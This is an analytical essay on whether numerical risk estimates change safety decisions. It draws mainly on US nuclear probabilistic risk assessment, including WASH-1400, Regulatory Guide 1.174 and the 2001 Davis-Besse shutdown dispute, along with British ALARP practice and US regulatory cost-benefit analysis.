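# Does Putting a Number on Risk Change Safety Decisions?

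## What is explicit risk quantification, and how could we tell that it changed a decision?

Explicit risk quantification is the practice of stating the probability and size of a possible harm in numbers rather than in words such as "low" or "negligible". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts a worker's chance of dying in an accident at work in Great Britain at below one in 100,000 a year, which is an explicit estimate. But it describes an employee's lifetime risk of asthma from an unnamed substance only as "significant", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand.

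Regulators managed risk long before they put figures on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based many of its early rules on experience, test results and expert judgement, and says it did not systematically quantify accident probabilities until 1975. Those early rules still reflected judgements about risk, through spare safety margins and layers of backup equipment. The question is therefore what explicit numbers add to judgements that officials were already making. Companies that build advanced AI systems now face a similar question as they decide whether to include numerical risk estimates in their safety policies. Most of the evidence comes from three older practices.

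Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they list the chains of failures that could end in an accident, estimate how often each would occur, and add the results together. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, describe it as a way of working out which accidents are possible, how probable each one is, and how much harm it would do. The best-known result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that would severely damage the nuclear fuel. It doesn't measure harm to people. Fuller assessments, which NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* outlines, also estimate how often radioactivity would escape from the plant, and the injuries and contaminated land that would follow. The NRC nonetheless uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for a health goal, under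 which the risk of fatal cancer from a plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

British employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Inspectors usually judge this by comparing an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, without any calculation. Risk calculations are used mainly for high hazards, complex sites and new technologies, where they help in judging whether the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Even there, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the calculation as one consideration among several.

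Cost-benefit analysis compares the money value of a measure's benefits, including any deaths it would prevent, with its costs. US agencies under the president have had to prepare one for each major regulation since 1981. To value prevented deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $5 million.

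*Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) describes such an analysis for leaded petrol in the early 1980s. Government analysts estimated that a faster phase-out would cost less than $2 billion and that lower blood pressure among adults would be worth more than $18 billion. Children's health, car maintenance and cleaner exhausts added roughly another $5.5 billion, so the estimated benefits would have exceeded the cost even without the blood-pressure benefit.

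### A small risk assessment, worked through

A hypothetical reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years on average. It has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in every 100 times operators call on it, and the fuel is damaged only if both fail. In a real assessment, analysts would draw the possible sequences of events in a branching diagram called an event tree, and the ways each safety system could fail in a second diagram called a fault tree.

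If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Multiplying by the one-in-100 yearly frequency of the initial fault gives a core damage frequency of one in a million per year. But two similar pumps may share a design flaw or a maintenance crew. Suppose a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both at once.

| | Pumps fail independently | A tenth of failures share a cause |
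|---|---|---|
| Initial fault, per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both pumps fail by coincidence | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 0.009² = 0.000081 |
| Both pumps fail from a shared cause | 0 | 0.001 |
| Both pumps fail, either way | 0.0001 | 0.001081 |
| Core damage, per year | 1 in a million | about 11 in a million |

The pumps are equally reliable in both columns, but one assumption about how their failures are related makes the calculated risk eleven times as high in the right-hand column. That assumption also changes what a sensible owner would buy. If the failures are independent, a third identical pump would cut the risk a hundredfold. If the shared cause would disable the third pump too, adding it would cut the risk by only about 7 per cent, and the money would be better spent on a different kind of pump or on separate maintenance.

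Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. An NRC handbook for risk analysts presents it as a simple option for when data are scarce, while the agency's own plant models use a finer method that distinguishes failures of two, three or more components. The NRC and the Idaho National Laboratory maintain an industry-wide database of such failures for estimating the figures, but some kinds have few recorded cases. In 1998, pump packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven emergency pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, where the different drives were meant to keep both pumps from failing together. Because so few cases like this exist, the NRC advises its analysts to treat them as an uncertainty rather than model them explicitly, so the final frequency does not show them.

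The figure is also hard to correct from experience. The two columns imply one core damage accident in 10,000 years or one in about 900 years across 100 reactors like this one, so several decades without an accident would be unsurprising under either. A PRA sets out what analysts currently know and believe, and Siu and colleagues are firm that it is not a prediction. It can also omit accident sequences that nobody has thought of.

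An estimate leads to action only through a decision rule, which sets in advance which estimates lead to which actions, such as "Adopt the measure if its benefits exceed its costs". The rule has to specify which number to use, such as the median or the mean, and that choice can decide the result. In an example from Siu and colleagues, analysts place a plant's core damage frequency between one and 100 in a million per year, with 90 per cent probability. The median is ten in a million, but the mean is 27 in a million because it includes the small chance of a much higher frequency. Under a limit of 20 in a million, the plant would pass if the rule used the median and fail if it used the mean. NRC staff who wrote the guidance on changes to plant licences considered using two criteria and settled on the mean.

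Few regulators bind themselves to such a rule. NRC policy is that PRA results are never the sole basis for a decision, and HSE has the same policy on cost-benefit calculations. Hahn and Tetlock, who favour more economic analysis, would also let unquantified factors change the decision. That is defensible because a result can depend heavily on one beta factor, but it makes it hard to tell from the procedure itself how a number affected a decision.

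### Four ways a number can matter

Quantifying a risk can reverse a decision. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to eliminate the rule on lead in petrol. Christopher DeMuth, the official in charge of reviewing it, recalled that "a very fine piece of analysis" convinced everyone that the health harms were far greater than they had thought, and the government adopted a much tighter programme than the one it had inherited.

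A number can also have a smaller effect, changing the details of a decision but not the choice itself. The lead analysis did this too. Using a model of the refining industry, the analysts estimated that refiners would save a further $200 million if they could bank early reductions and use the credit later. Such changes can be very valuable. Hahn and Tetlock think, though they concede that they cannot prove it, that analysis adds at least a billion dollars a year in net benefits to many regulatory proposals.

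Numbers can also change what people look at first. When something goes wrong at a US reactor, NRC staff estimate how likely core damage was under the circumstances and consider that estimate when deciding how large an inspection team to send. This use requires less accuracy. In the pump example, shared causes are a bigger risk than coincidence if they account for more than about 1 per cent of pump failures. An analyst who could not say whether the true share was 3 per cent or 20 per cent would still know to inspect the maintenance the pumps share first.

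Finally, a number may only justify a choice that officials have already made on other grounds. *Thinking Ahead, Looking Back* (Coglianese, 2013), a study of how governments analyse regulations in advance, reports critics' fear that such analysis is malleable enough to become "merely a rationalization". It also reports a reply that published analysis gives courts, legislators and the public reasons they can examine. A number that leaves the original decision unchanged may therefore still affect later oversight.

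Different people can use the same analysis in several of these ways. For example, an engineer may use a figure to rank repairs, and a lawyer may then quote that figure to defend the budget.

### Why influence is hard to prove

To tell whether a number changed a decision, we have to compare that decision with the one that would have been made without the number. For leaded petrol, the administration's earlier plan to scrap the rule is a fair substitute for what it would have decided otherwise. Most cases have no such record, because the analysis arrives while agency staff are still arguing over half-formed options. Afterwards, even the participants may not know what they would have done without it.

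Deterrence makes it harder to tell whether analysis changed a decision. Officials who expect a reviewer to check their figures may never propose a rule that would fail. Hahn and Tetlock suggest that this deterrence could be the most important function of economic analysis, and they accept that most statistical studies would miss it. The argument is plausible, but one could make the same argument if there were no deterrent effect. They also mention that lawmakers might respond to review by finding ways around it.

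A regulator who acts after reading a risk estimate may be responding to the facts it summarises, in which case a plain description of those facts would have been enough. An engineer who learns that one crew services both pumps can split the work between two crews without calculating the risk. The same may be true of the lead case. DeMuth credited the analysis with showing how harmful lead was, which is a finding about health, and his remark doesn't make clear how much the conversion into dollars contributed.

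Later results do not resolve the difficulty. Coglianese describes how a government's procedures shape a regulation, which changes behaviour and then conditions in the world, with outside influences entering along the way. Fewer accidents after the introduction of PRA could reflect better training or newer equipment. A number might also change a decision for the worse, so influence and benefit need separate evidence.

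Agreement between an estimate and a decision is therefore weak evidence that the estimate changed the decision. Cases are more informative when written records show that officials were leaning towards one decision and the estimate supported another.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Statistical studies look for patterns across many decisions that no single case could establish. Farrow, whose work Hahn and Tetlock summarise, took 69 regulations that US agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991 and tested whether the rejected ones cost more per statistical life saved, after allowing for other factors. They cost only slightly more, and the final rules were no better value than the proposals. Hahn and Tetlock conclude from this and other work that there is "little compelling evidence" of a large overall effect. They are right not to rule one out, because a sample of 69 could easily miss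 a moderate effect and excludes any rule that an agency dropped before proposing it. Simple counts are even less informative. In 2006 the White House budget office reviewed 600 rules and accepted 69 per cent of them with changes, but that percentage does not separate changes prompted by the figures from changes made for other reasons.

Interviews get closer to people's reasons. Morgenstern, whose work is also in Hahn and Tetlock's review, asked economists about twelve environmental regulations they had worked on. All of them thought the analysis had improved the rule, and they reported lower costs in all twelve cases and higher benefits in five. Some said it had not typically changed how the agency framed the problem, which suggests that the analysis adjusted details much more than it reversed decisions. The economists were judging the usefulness of their own profession, so their praise is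 less credible than their remark about framing, which went against their interest.

Case files can show whether officials had a preference before the estimate existed. If a dated memorandum records one, and it survived unchanged, the estimate probably did not drive the choice. However, officials write files with later readers in mind, and researchers tend to pick the dramatic cases. One remedy is to pool case studies and code them in the same way. *The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Dunlop, Maggetti and colleagues, 2012) did so for 31 British and European Union assessments of proposed rules. It separated four uses: political, as when ministers keep control of officials; instrumental, to inform the policy; communicative, in dialogue with interested parties; and perfunctory, for form's sake. Instrumental use was "not so rare" in the sample, which counts against the view that such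 assessments are always done for show. It does not establish that the assessments changed decisions, because an official can consult an analysis in good faith and still keep the same preference.

Only experiments directly supply the missing comparison. A researcher gives two randomly chosen groups the same safety problem, shows a risk estimate to one of them, and compares their choices. Psychologists have used this approach to study anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have already seen. If the other group receives the facts behind the estimate in words, the experiment can separate the effect of the number from that of the facts. But it cannot reproduce the setting of a real decision. A participant may decide alone in a few minutes with nothing at stake, whereas a reactor licence passes through engineers, lawyers and commissioners who can each ask where the figure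 came from.

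## Did probabilistic risk assessment change how nuclear plants are run and regulated?

American nuclear regulation is an unusually clear test because officials had committed to an estimate of accident risk before anyone had a working method for calculating it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over as regulator in 1975, had long maintained that the chance of a disastrous reactor accident was around one in a million a year. The first full PRA produced a much higher figure.

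### A study commissioned to reassure

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory published WASH-740, which estimated that the worst possible reactor accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. The one-in-a-million figure came from a poll of experts. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission offered this figure as context while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact value. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts had refused to give a number because they thought it would encourage the belief that anyone could work one out.

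An update in 1965 made the AEC's position worse. Reactors had grown, so the estimated worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. Two attempts to calculate the probability of a major accident gave unusable answers. One, based on very limited operating data, was one accident every 500 years of operation. The other ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10,000 trillion. The AEC did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it, the agency refused but promised a new study. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study.

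The AEC's general manager hoped the new study would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, perhaps the agency's most influential commissioner, feared it would do the opposite and opposed estimating casualties at all. He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects, though Rasmussen's team had done little of the detailed analysis by then. The estimate swayed the decision because it matched what the commissioners already believed.

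The August 1974 draft of WASH-1400 put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the accepted figure. It found that most of the risk came from small leaks, operators' mistakes and failures with a shared cause. The sudden rupture of a large pipe, which designers had concentrated on, mattered less. Rasmussen's team also estimated that most accidents would do far less harm than people feared.

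The AEC presented the results as good news anyway. Ramey had added a section comparing reactors with cars, aeroplanes and other everyday dangers, and this became the executive summary. The agency's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Poker odds can be calculated exactly, however, and Rasmussen had warned from the outset that his results would lack precision.

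### Withdrawal and revival

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall, whose committee was holding hearings on the study, complained to the NRC that the study's presentation had misled people about how certain its conclusions were. The agency appointed seven outside experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist. In their 1978 review, they praised the method, particularly fault trees, but concluded that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainties, been too optimistic about evacuations, and dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. Their harshest criticism was of the executive summary and its "soothing tones".

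In January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the summary and warned against using absolute risk figures uncritically. Lewis told them that the uncertainties were too large for him to learn anything useful from the study about the safety of civilian reactors. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled that the decision had a "chilling effect on the staff", according to Wellock's post *The Reactor Safety Study* on the agency's blog.

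Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its normal cooling pumps stopped, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps that the reactor needed. Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. They had not predicted the exact sequence, and they had studied a pressurised-water reactor of a different design.

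The accident shows that the estimate alone had changed little. The study had come out more than three years earlier, and Lewis's group had warned only months before the accident that the NRC was giving small leaks and human error too little attention. General Electric had raised the danger of small mishaps with the AEC in the 1960s. Robert Bernero, an NRC official, said in 1983 that the nuclear community had fixated on whether total risk met a goal and neglected the practical uses of the analysis, which had anticipated this sort of accident. Lochbaum (2000), in *Failing the Grade*, a critical report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, uses the remark as an epigraph.

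### What changed in the 1980s

Two official investigations of Three Mile Island recommended wider use of PRA, and the method spread. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted at least 18 new assessments between 1975 and 1983. GAO's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985) concluded from documents and interviews that the method had led to improvements "that otherwise would not have been made". The owner of one plant discovered that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system, reported the fault and quickly corrected it.

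That example is good evidence that the analysis mattered but weak evidence that the numbers did, because an engineer who traces the wiring and finds a single point of failure can tell that it should be removed without knowing its probability. GAO made a similar distinction when it told the NRC not to rely solely or primarily on the final risk figures. A full assessment could also cost an owner several million dollars and take two years, and the NRC spent between $200,000 and $600,000 reviewing each of four large ones.

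Probabilities mattered more in the dispute about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when inserted. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in every 1,000 attempts. Each reactor needed it about once a year, so a fleet of 1,000 could expect one failure annually. General Electric replied that the odds were less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who later recruited Rasmussen, called the company's figure "nonsense". The argument lasted until 1984, when the NRC issued a rule requiring owners to reduce the risk.

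A second new rule, in 1988, dealt with the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, which Rasmussen's team had identified in 1975 as an important route to a meltdown. Risk estimates supported a stricter requirement in both cases, and *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the NEI, the industry's trade association, credits both rules to risk analysis. The delays of 15 and 13 years suggest that an estimate can keep a problem on the agenda without forcing anyone to resolve it.

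Companies also used estimates to resist regulation. In 1981 the industry began a research programme on severe accidents, and by 1984 it had concluded that such accidents were extremely improbable and would release much less radioactivity than earlier studies had calculated. Bartel describes the conclusions as part of an effort to prevent new rules.

### Safety goals and a search of every plant

In August 1986 the commissioners adopted goals that defined an acceptable level of risk. Besides the cancer goal, they decided that an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. Accidents killed 95,644 Americans in 1997, or roughly 350 in every million. At that rate, a reactor should add no more than about one in three million to a neighbour's yearly risk of prompt death.

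Lochbaum calculates that this goal would permit an accident that killed 100,000 people about once in 1,000 years. He gets this figure by applying the 0.1 per cent to the national death toll, although the goal limits the risk to an average individual living near a plant. His better argument is that people regard one disaster with thousands of deaths as worse than the same number of separate deaths, while the average individual risk is the same in both cases.

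Few plant owners calculated risks all the way through to deaths, so the NRC adopted substitutes that it could check. It uses core damage frequency in place of the cancer goal and large early release frequency in place of the goal for prompt deaths. Large early release frequency is the estimated yearly chance of a major escape of radioactivity soon after an accident begins.

In 1988 the NRC also asked every owner to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to use a PRA. These individual plant examinations were the widest use of the method so far. Only 20 per cent of plants reported a "vulnerability", according to *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996), a review of the results. That share reveals little, because the NRC let each owner define the word. Most owners identified improvements that they had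 not classed as fixes for a vulnerability. Like the economists whom Morgenstern interviewed about environmental rules, they seem to have used the analysis mainly to adjust details.

A companion programme from 1991 covered earthquakes, fires, high winds and floods, and every operating plant took part. NRC staff checked whether each owner's process could find weaknesses and lead to cost-effective repairs. According to NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002), they did not try to verify the results. The review was a reasonable way to prompt owners to look for problems, but unverified results would have been a poor basis for deciding which safety measures they could drop.

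In 1995, the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) more widely in all their regulatory work. Since then, NRC policy has been to use PRA to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in existing requirements and, where appropriate, to support additional ones. The commissioners expected the policy to improve safety decisions, make more efficient use of staff and reduce the burden on plant owners.

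### How Regulatory Guide 1.174 handles a request

The NRC put the policy into practice in 1998 with Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers owners' requests to change the terms of a plant's licence, for example to test a valve less often. The guide is voluntary, and owners can justify a change in other ways. The current edition, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC, 2018), sets out roughly the following procedure.

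1. The owner defines the change and shows that it complies with existing regulations, or asks for an exemption.
2. Engineers check that the plant would keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection. They have to consider, among other things, whether the change could create a new shared cause of failure, like the common maintenance crew in the pump example.
3. Analysts calculate core damage frequency and large early release frequency with and without the change.
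4. NRC staff compare the increases, and the plant's totals, with the guide's limits.
5. The owner proposes a way of monitoring the equipment afterwards, to check that the assumptions hold.

NRC staff then consider all of this together. A low figure at the fourth step does not make up for a failure at the second, because the engineering checks are partly meant to catch accidents the analysts have not imagined.

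The limits for core damage frequency, as engineers usually quote them, depend mostly on how much a proposed change would increase it. If the increase is below one in a million a year, the NRC will consider the request even without a calculation of the plant's total. If it is between one and ten in a million, the owner must show that the total is below 100 in a million. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases. The limits for large early releases are one-tenth as high, and a request has to meet both sets.

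Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of three in 100,000, or 30 in a million, and its owner makes two requests.

| Core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30 | 30 |
| Increase | 0.4 | 20 |
| After the change | 30.4 | 50 |
| Relative increase | about 1 per cent | about 67 per cent |
| Result under the guide | Small enough to consider | Too large to consider normally |

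Request B fails even though the plant would still be at half the ceiling of 100 in a million. The owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee calculated a frequency of 80 in a million a year, and the NRC licensed the plant in 1996. The guide therefore stops the owner of a safer plant from letting its risk rise to the level of a riskier one, but does not require the owner of the riskier plant to reduce its risk.

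The ruling on Request A depends on the quality of the assessment. If the analysts had underestimated every figure tenfold, the true total would be 300 in a million and the true increase four in a million, and the request would fail. An owner could also try to split Request B into 50 requests the size of Request A. To prevent this, the guide calls for tracking the cumulative effect of successive changes.

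The NRC's staff acknowledge that, in theory, the agency could have let owners drop any safety measure that was not needed for adequate protection and did not justify its cost. In the guide, they chose to allow only small increases in risk because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems kept appearing, even in a mature industry.

### Ranking inspection findings by risk

Until the late 1990s, NRC staff graded each plant every 12 to 24 months on broad areas such as operations and maintenance. In 2000 the agency replaced this with the Reactor Oversight Process, in which staff colour-code each inspection finding by importance. For faults that could contribute to a reactor accident, green normally means an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million a year. White starts at one in a million, yellow at ten in a million and red at 100 in a million. A safety violation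 that raised the frequency by 20 in a million, the same amount as Request B, would be rated yellow.

The NRC uses the colours of a plant's findings and performance indicators to place it in one of five columns. A plant in the first column receives the minimum number of inspection hours, a plant in the second or third receives more, and the owner of a plant in the fifth can lose its licence. This is the closest thing to a decision rule in American nuclear regulation, and the clearest case of a risk estimate changing what inspectors do.

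About three-quarters of plants were in the first column in the system's first year, and all of them were by the end of 2019. NEI takes this as a sign of continued improvement, and it may be one. But for many of the performance indicators, the NRC set the boundary between green and white so that about 95 per cent of the industry would have been green on its 1997 and 1998 record, rather than basing it on a risk calculation. Once every plant is green, the colours also stop helping inspectors decide which plants need more attention.

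Some important matters, such as safety culture (the attitudes and habits of a plant's staff), do not fit the system easily. After workers found severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, the NRC moved to include safety culture in its oversight. GAO thought this could give earlier warning of decline, but some in the industry objected that anything so hard to measure would make oversight subjective. An established set of numbers can make other evidence look less legitimate, even if that evidence is just as useful.

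### Which way did requirements move?

The industry argues that risk estimates moved effort towards what matters for safety. Under a 2004 rule, for instance, owners who opt in can relax special requirements for safety equipment that turns out to be unimportant, but must tighten requirements for ordinary equipment that turns out to be important. Owners also use risk estimates to choose which pipe welds to inspect, which reduces the radiation workers receive from checking welds that hardly affect safety.

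The best evidence that probabilistic risk assessment changed nuclear plants comes from the fire rules. About half of American plants voluntarily switched from prescriptive fire rules to a risk-based alternative. In switching, most owners re-examined the whole plant instead of relying on exemptions they already held, and almost all made physical changes that lowered core damage frequency. About half of the plants that switched reported less risk than if they had strictly followed the old rule, while some reported increases within the limits of Regulatory Guide 1.174. The Nuclear Energy Institute puts the overall reduction at roughly 50 per cent. These figures come from the owners' own models, but the owners did make the modifications, which followed directly from the analysis.

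NEI's broader claim, that the industry's average core damage frequency has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s, is harder to accept. NEI attributes part of the fall to better models. To separate real improvement from changes in modelling, its analysts ran the NRC's models of six plant types with old and new data on faults and equipment failures. Core damage frequency fell by a factor of 4.3 on average, and by 2.7 to 6.8 for individual types.

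This is good evidence that plants became more reliable. NEI attributes the improvement to risk-based methods, but it offers no comparison that could isolate their effect. Unplanned reactor shutdowns had already fallen from 285 in 1988 to 157 in 1995, before the new policy could have had much effect, although the plant examinations were under way by then. NEI also credits better management, a strong regulator and the industry's own inspection body, which its chief executives founded around the time of Three Mile Island. In the same study, equipment was out of service for testing and maintenance slightly more often, mainly because risk-based rules allowed longer repairs while the reactor was running.

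Lochbaum argues that plant owners used the numbers mainly to do less. The NRC let the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa test certain valves every ten years instead of every two, and let the San Onofre plant in California relax checks on valves that protect its main steam lines. In another case, it approved quarterly tests instead of monthly ones. Owners had a financial reason to ask for these changes because they faced competition in newly deregulated electricity markets.

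Lochbaum also argues that the assessments were too weak to support such decisions. Analysts left out design errors and damage from ageing, and they assumed that plants complied with every safety requirement, although owners reported more than 1,000 violations a year. At Watts Bar, the owner first calculated a core damage frequency of one in 3,030 a year, which was above the NRC's benchmark, and later revised it to one in 12,500, which was below it. Lochbaum suspects manipulation but does not show which assumptions changed, so the revision could also reflect corrected errors or improvements to the plant. His evidence that owners relaxed tests is solid, but he does not show that this led to more failures.

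The two cases are more compatible than either side suggests. Risk estimates supported important new requirements in the 1980s, especially the rules on control rods and power failures. After 1995 they also supported many relaxations, and the procedures made it easier to relax requirements than to add them. An owner may drop a test if the added risk is small. To impose a new requirement on a plant that already has its licence (a backfit), the NRC must generally show that it would increase safety substantially and be worth the cost, or that adequate protection depends on it. In 1998 the agency's senior staff official conceded that risk-informed changes might have difficulty meeting either standard.

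If a valve test lowers core damage frequency by 0.4 in a million, the owner of a plant that already carries it out can use the calculation to argue for dropping it, but the NRC can hardly use the same calculation to require the test at a plant that doesn't. Over many such decisions, small safety measures would tend to disappear and few would replace them, even if every estimate were accurate. Tracking cumulative changes limits this drift but does not reverse it. But some of the dropped measures were wasteful, and owners may spend the savings on more important equipment, as many did when they switched fire rules.

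### The rewriting of the rules since 2025

This imbalance matters more now that the NRC has been told to revise its regulations wholesale. President Donald Trump ordered the revision in May 2025 in an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which gave the agency 18 months, until November 2026, to issue final rules. The order also instructs the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process so that it imposes fewer unnecessary burdens and responds to credible risks. That wording resembles the first half of the 1995 policy much more than the second.

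The order also tells the NRC to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. Analysts use this assumption to estimate deaths from an accident that exposes many people to a little radiation. If the agency abandoned it, the estimated death toll of such an accident would fall, while the core damage frequency would stay the same. New safety measures would then appear to save fewer lives for their cost and would be harder to justify.

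## What happened when nuclear regulators' judgement and the risk estimate pointed different ways?

NRC staff must weigh a risk estimate alongside engineering judgement, but the agency has no rule for which should prevail when they conflict. Two disputes drew enough outside scrutiny to show how officials chose. At Davis-Besse in 2001, managers dropped a shutdown order that their staff had drafted, and some officials gave a risk estimate as the reason. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, staff recommended filters that the dollar figures alone did not justify, and the commissioners declined to order them.

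### The order to shut Davis-Besse

The head of a reactor vessel is a steel lid about six inches thick. Tubes called nozzles pass through it, and the machinery that moves the control rods runs inside them. In 2001 cracks were found in the nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. If a crack ran far enough round a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could eject it, and cooling water would escape through the hole. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting the reactor down. The NRC asked the owners of Davis-Besse and similar plants to do so by 31 December 2001 or explain why their reactors were safe without an inspection.

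FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling. NRC staff had good reason to suspect a problem, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and in three of them the cracks ran around the nozzle. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had cracks and leaks too.

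According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which was written for licence changes. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the guide's five principles, compliance with existing rules. The required inspections left insulation in place over the vessel head, so nobody could see every nozzle. Staff therefore could not confirm that the plant had enough layers of protection, adequate safety margins or proper monitoring. They also thought the estimated risk was close to unacceptable and highly uncertain. At this point both their judgement and the risk estimate favoured a shutdown.

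During October and November, FirstEnergy sent more information and the NRC's own estimate kept changing. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order. At the end of November the agency told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to name an operator who would start emergency cooling in an accident, and to shut down by 16 February 2002. Some staff still had concerns, but none told managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle. Within days the NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order.

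One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing", because a slightly lower temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. But staff thought that an operator dedicated to emergency cooling would significantly reduce the risk. After approving the delay, they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the job to someone with other regular duties.

Davis-Besse shut down in February, and on 7 March FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the reaction, and acid leaking from the cracks had eaten through the steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding the water in. The lining wasn't designed to withstand the pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the fuel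 would probably have melted.

### Was the estimate above the limit?

NRC analysts put the chance of a cracked nozzle causing a loss of cooling water at one in 50 a year. FirstEnergy put the chance that such an accident would damage the core at one in 370. Multiplying the two gives an increase in core damage frequency of 54 in a million a year. Under its licence-change guidance, the NRC does not normally allow an increase of more than ten in a million, so GAO concluded that the agency had accepted an increase more than five times its own limit.

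The NRC (2004) rejected this as factually incorrect. In a letter to GAO, it called the figure of 54 in a million an "intermediate step" because it described the risk of running for a whole year without an inspection, which nobody had proposed. The agency said the increase was about five in a million once analysts allowed for the period being seven weeks, or about 0.13 of a year.

| | GAO's comparison | NRC's comparison |
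|---|---|---|
| Period counted | A full year at the higher risk | Seven weeks, averaged over a year |
| Increase in core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | 54 | about 5 |
| Usual maximum increase | 10 | 10 |
| Result | Not normally allowed | Allowed if the plant's total is below 100 |

The NRC is right that seven weeks of extra risk is less than a year of it. Its arithmetic is slightly off, since 0.13 times 54 is seven, not five, but seven is still below ten. However, averaging over a year can make a very dangerous condition look acceptable if it is brief. A reactor with a core damage frequency of one in 1,000 a year could run for three days and add only about eight in a million to its probability of core damage.

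GAO pointed out that Davis-Besse would not have met the NRC's separate guide for temporary relaxations of operating limits either. That guide caps the added probability of core damage at 0.5 in a million, about a tenth of the estimate for the seven weeks. The NRC replied that the cap applies only to decisions about how long equipment may be out of service.

The same estimate could therefore pass or fail depending on which comparison officials made, and no rule had settled beforehand which one to use. Officials later told GAO that they had found the risk acceptable because it was temporary and because the agency had allowed much higher risks at other plants, but they had not recorded this reasoning at the time. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its written assessment in December 2002, a year after the decision, and said it had written it in response to criticism from its own task force. In the assessment,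 the NRC called all three barriers against a release of radiation "intact and reliable", although FirstEnergy had found a hole in one of them nine months earlier. The assessment presumably described what staff had believed in 2001, but because it was written so late, it is weak evidence of what persuaded them.

### What the estimate left out

Leaving out corrosion was a more serious problem than the choice between five and 54. GAO hired three professors of nuclear engineering to examine the calculation, who found that it covered only cracks that could eject a nozzle. NRC staff had assumed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave a dry powder that does not attack steel. But this kind of corrosion had occurred at French plants during the previous decade. NRC staff had acknowledged the possibility in a 1994 internal memorandum, and concluded that corrosion would take at least six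 to nine years to threaten the vessel head.

The NRC replied that any risk assessment depends on complete and accurate information from the plant's owner. Its staff had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the vessel head during earlier shutdowns, and the leaks at the six similar plants had left only small dry deposits. The agency's task force also found that information from FirstEnergy was inconsistent with what it later discovered. This is a fair defence of the analysts, but it means the estimate relied on information from a company that wanted to keep its reactor running.

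The NRC also correctly pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same cavity. The delay therefore did not cause the corrosion, but it kept the reactor running for another seven weeks with only the lining holding in its cooling water.

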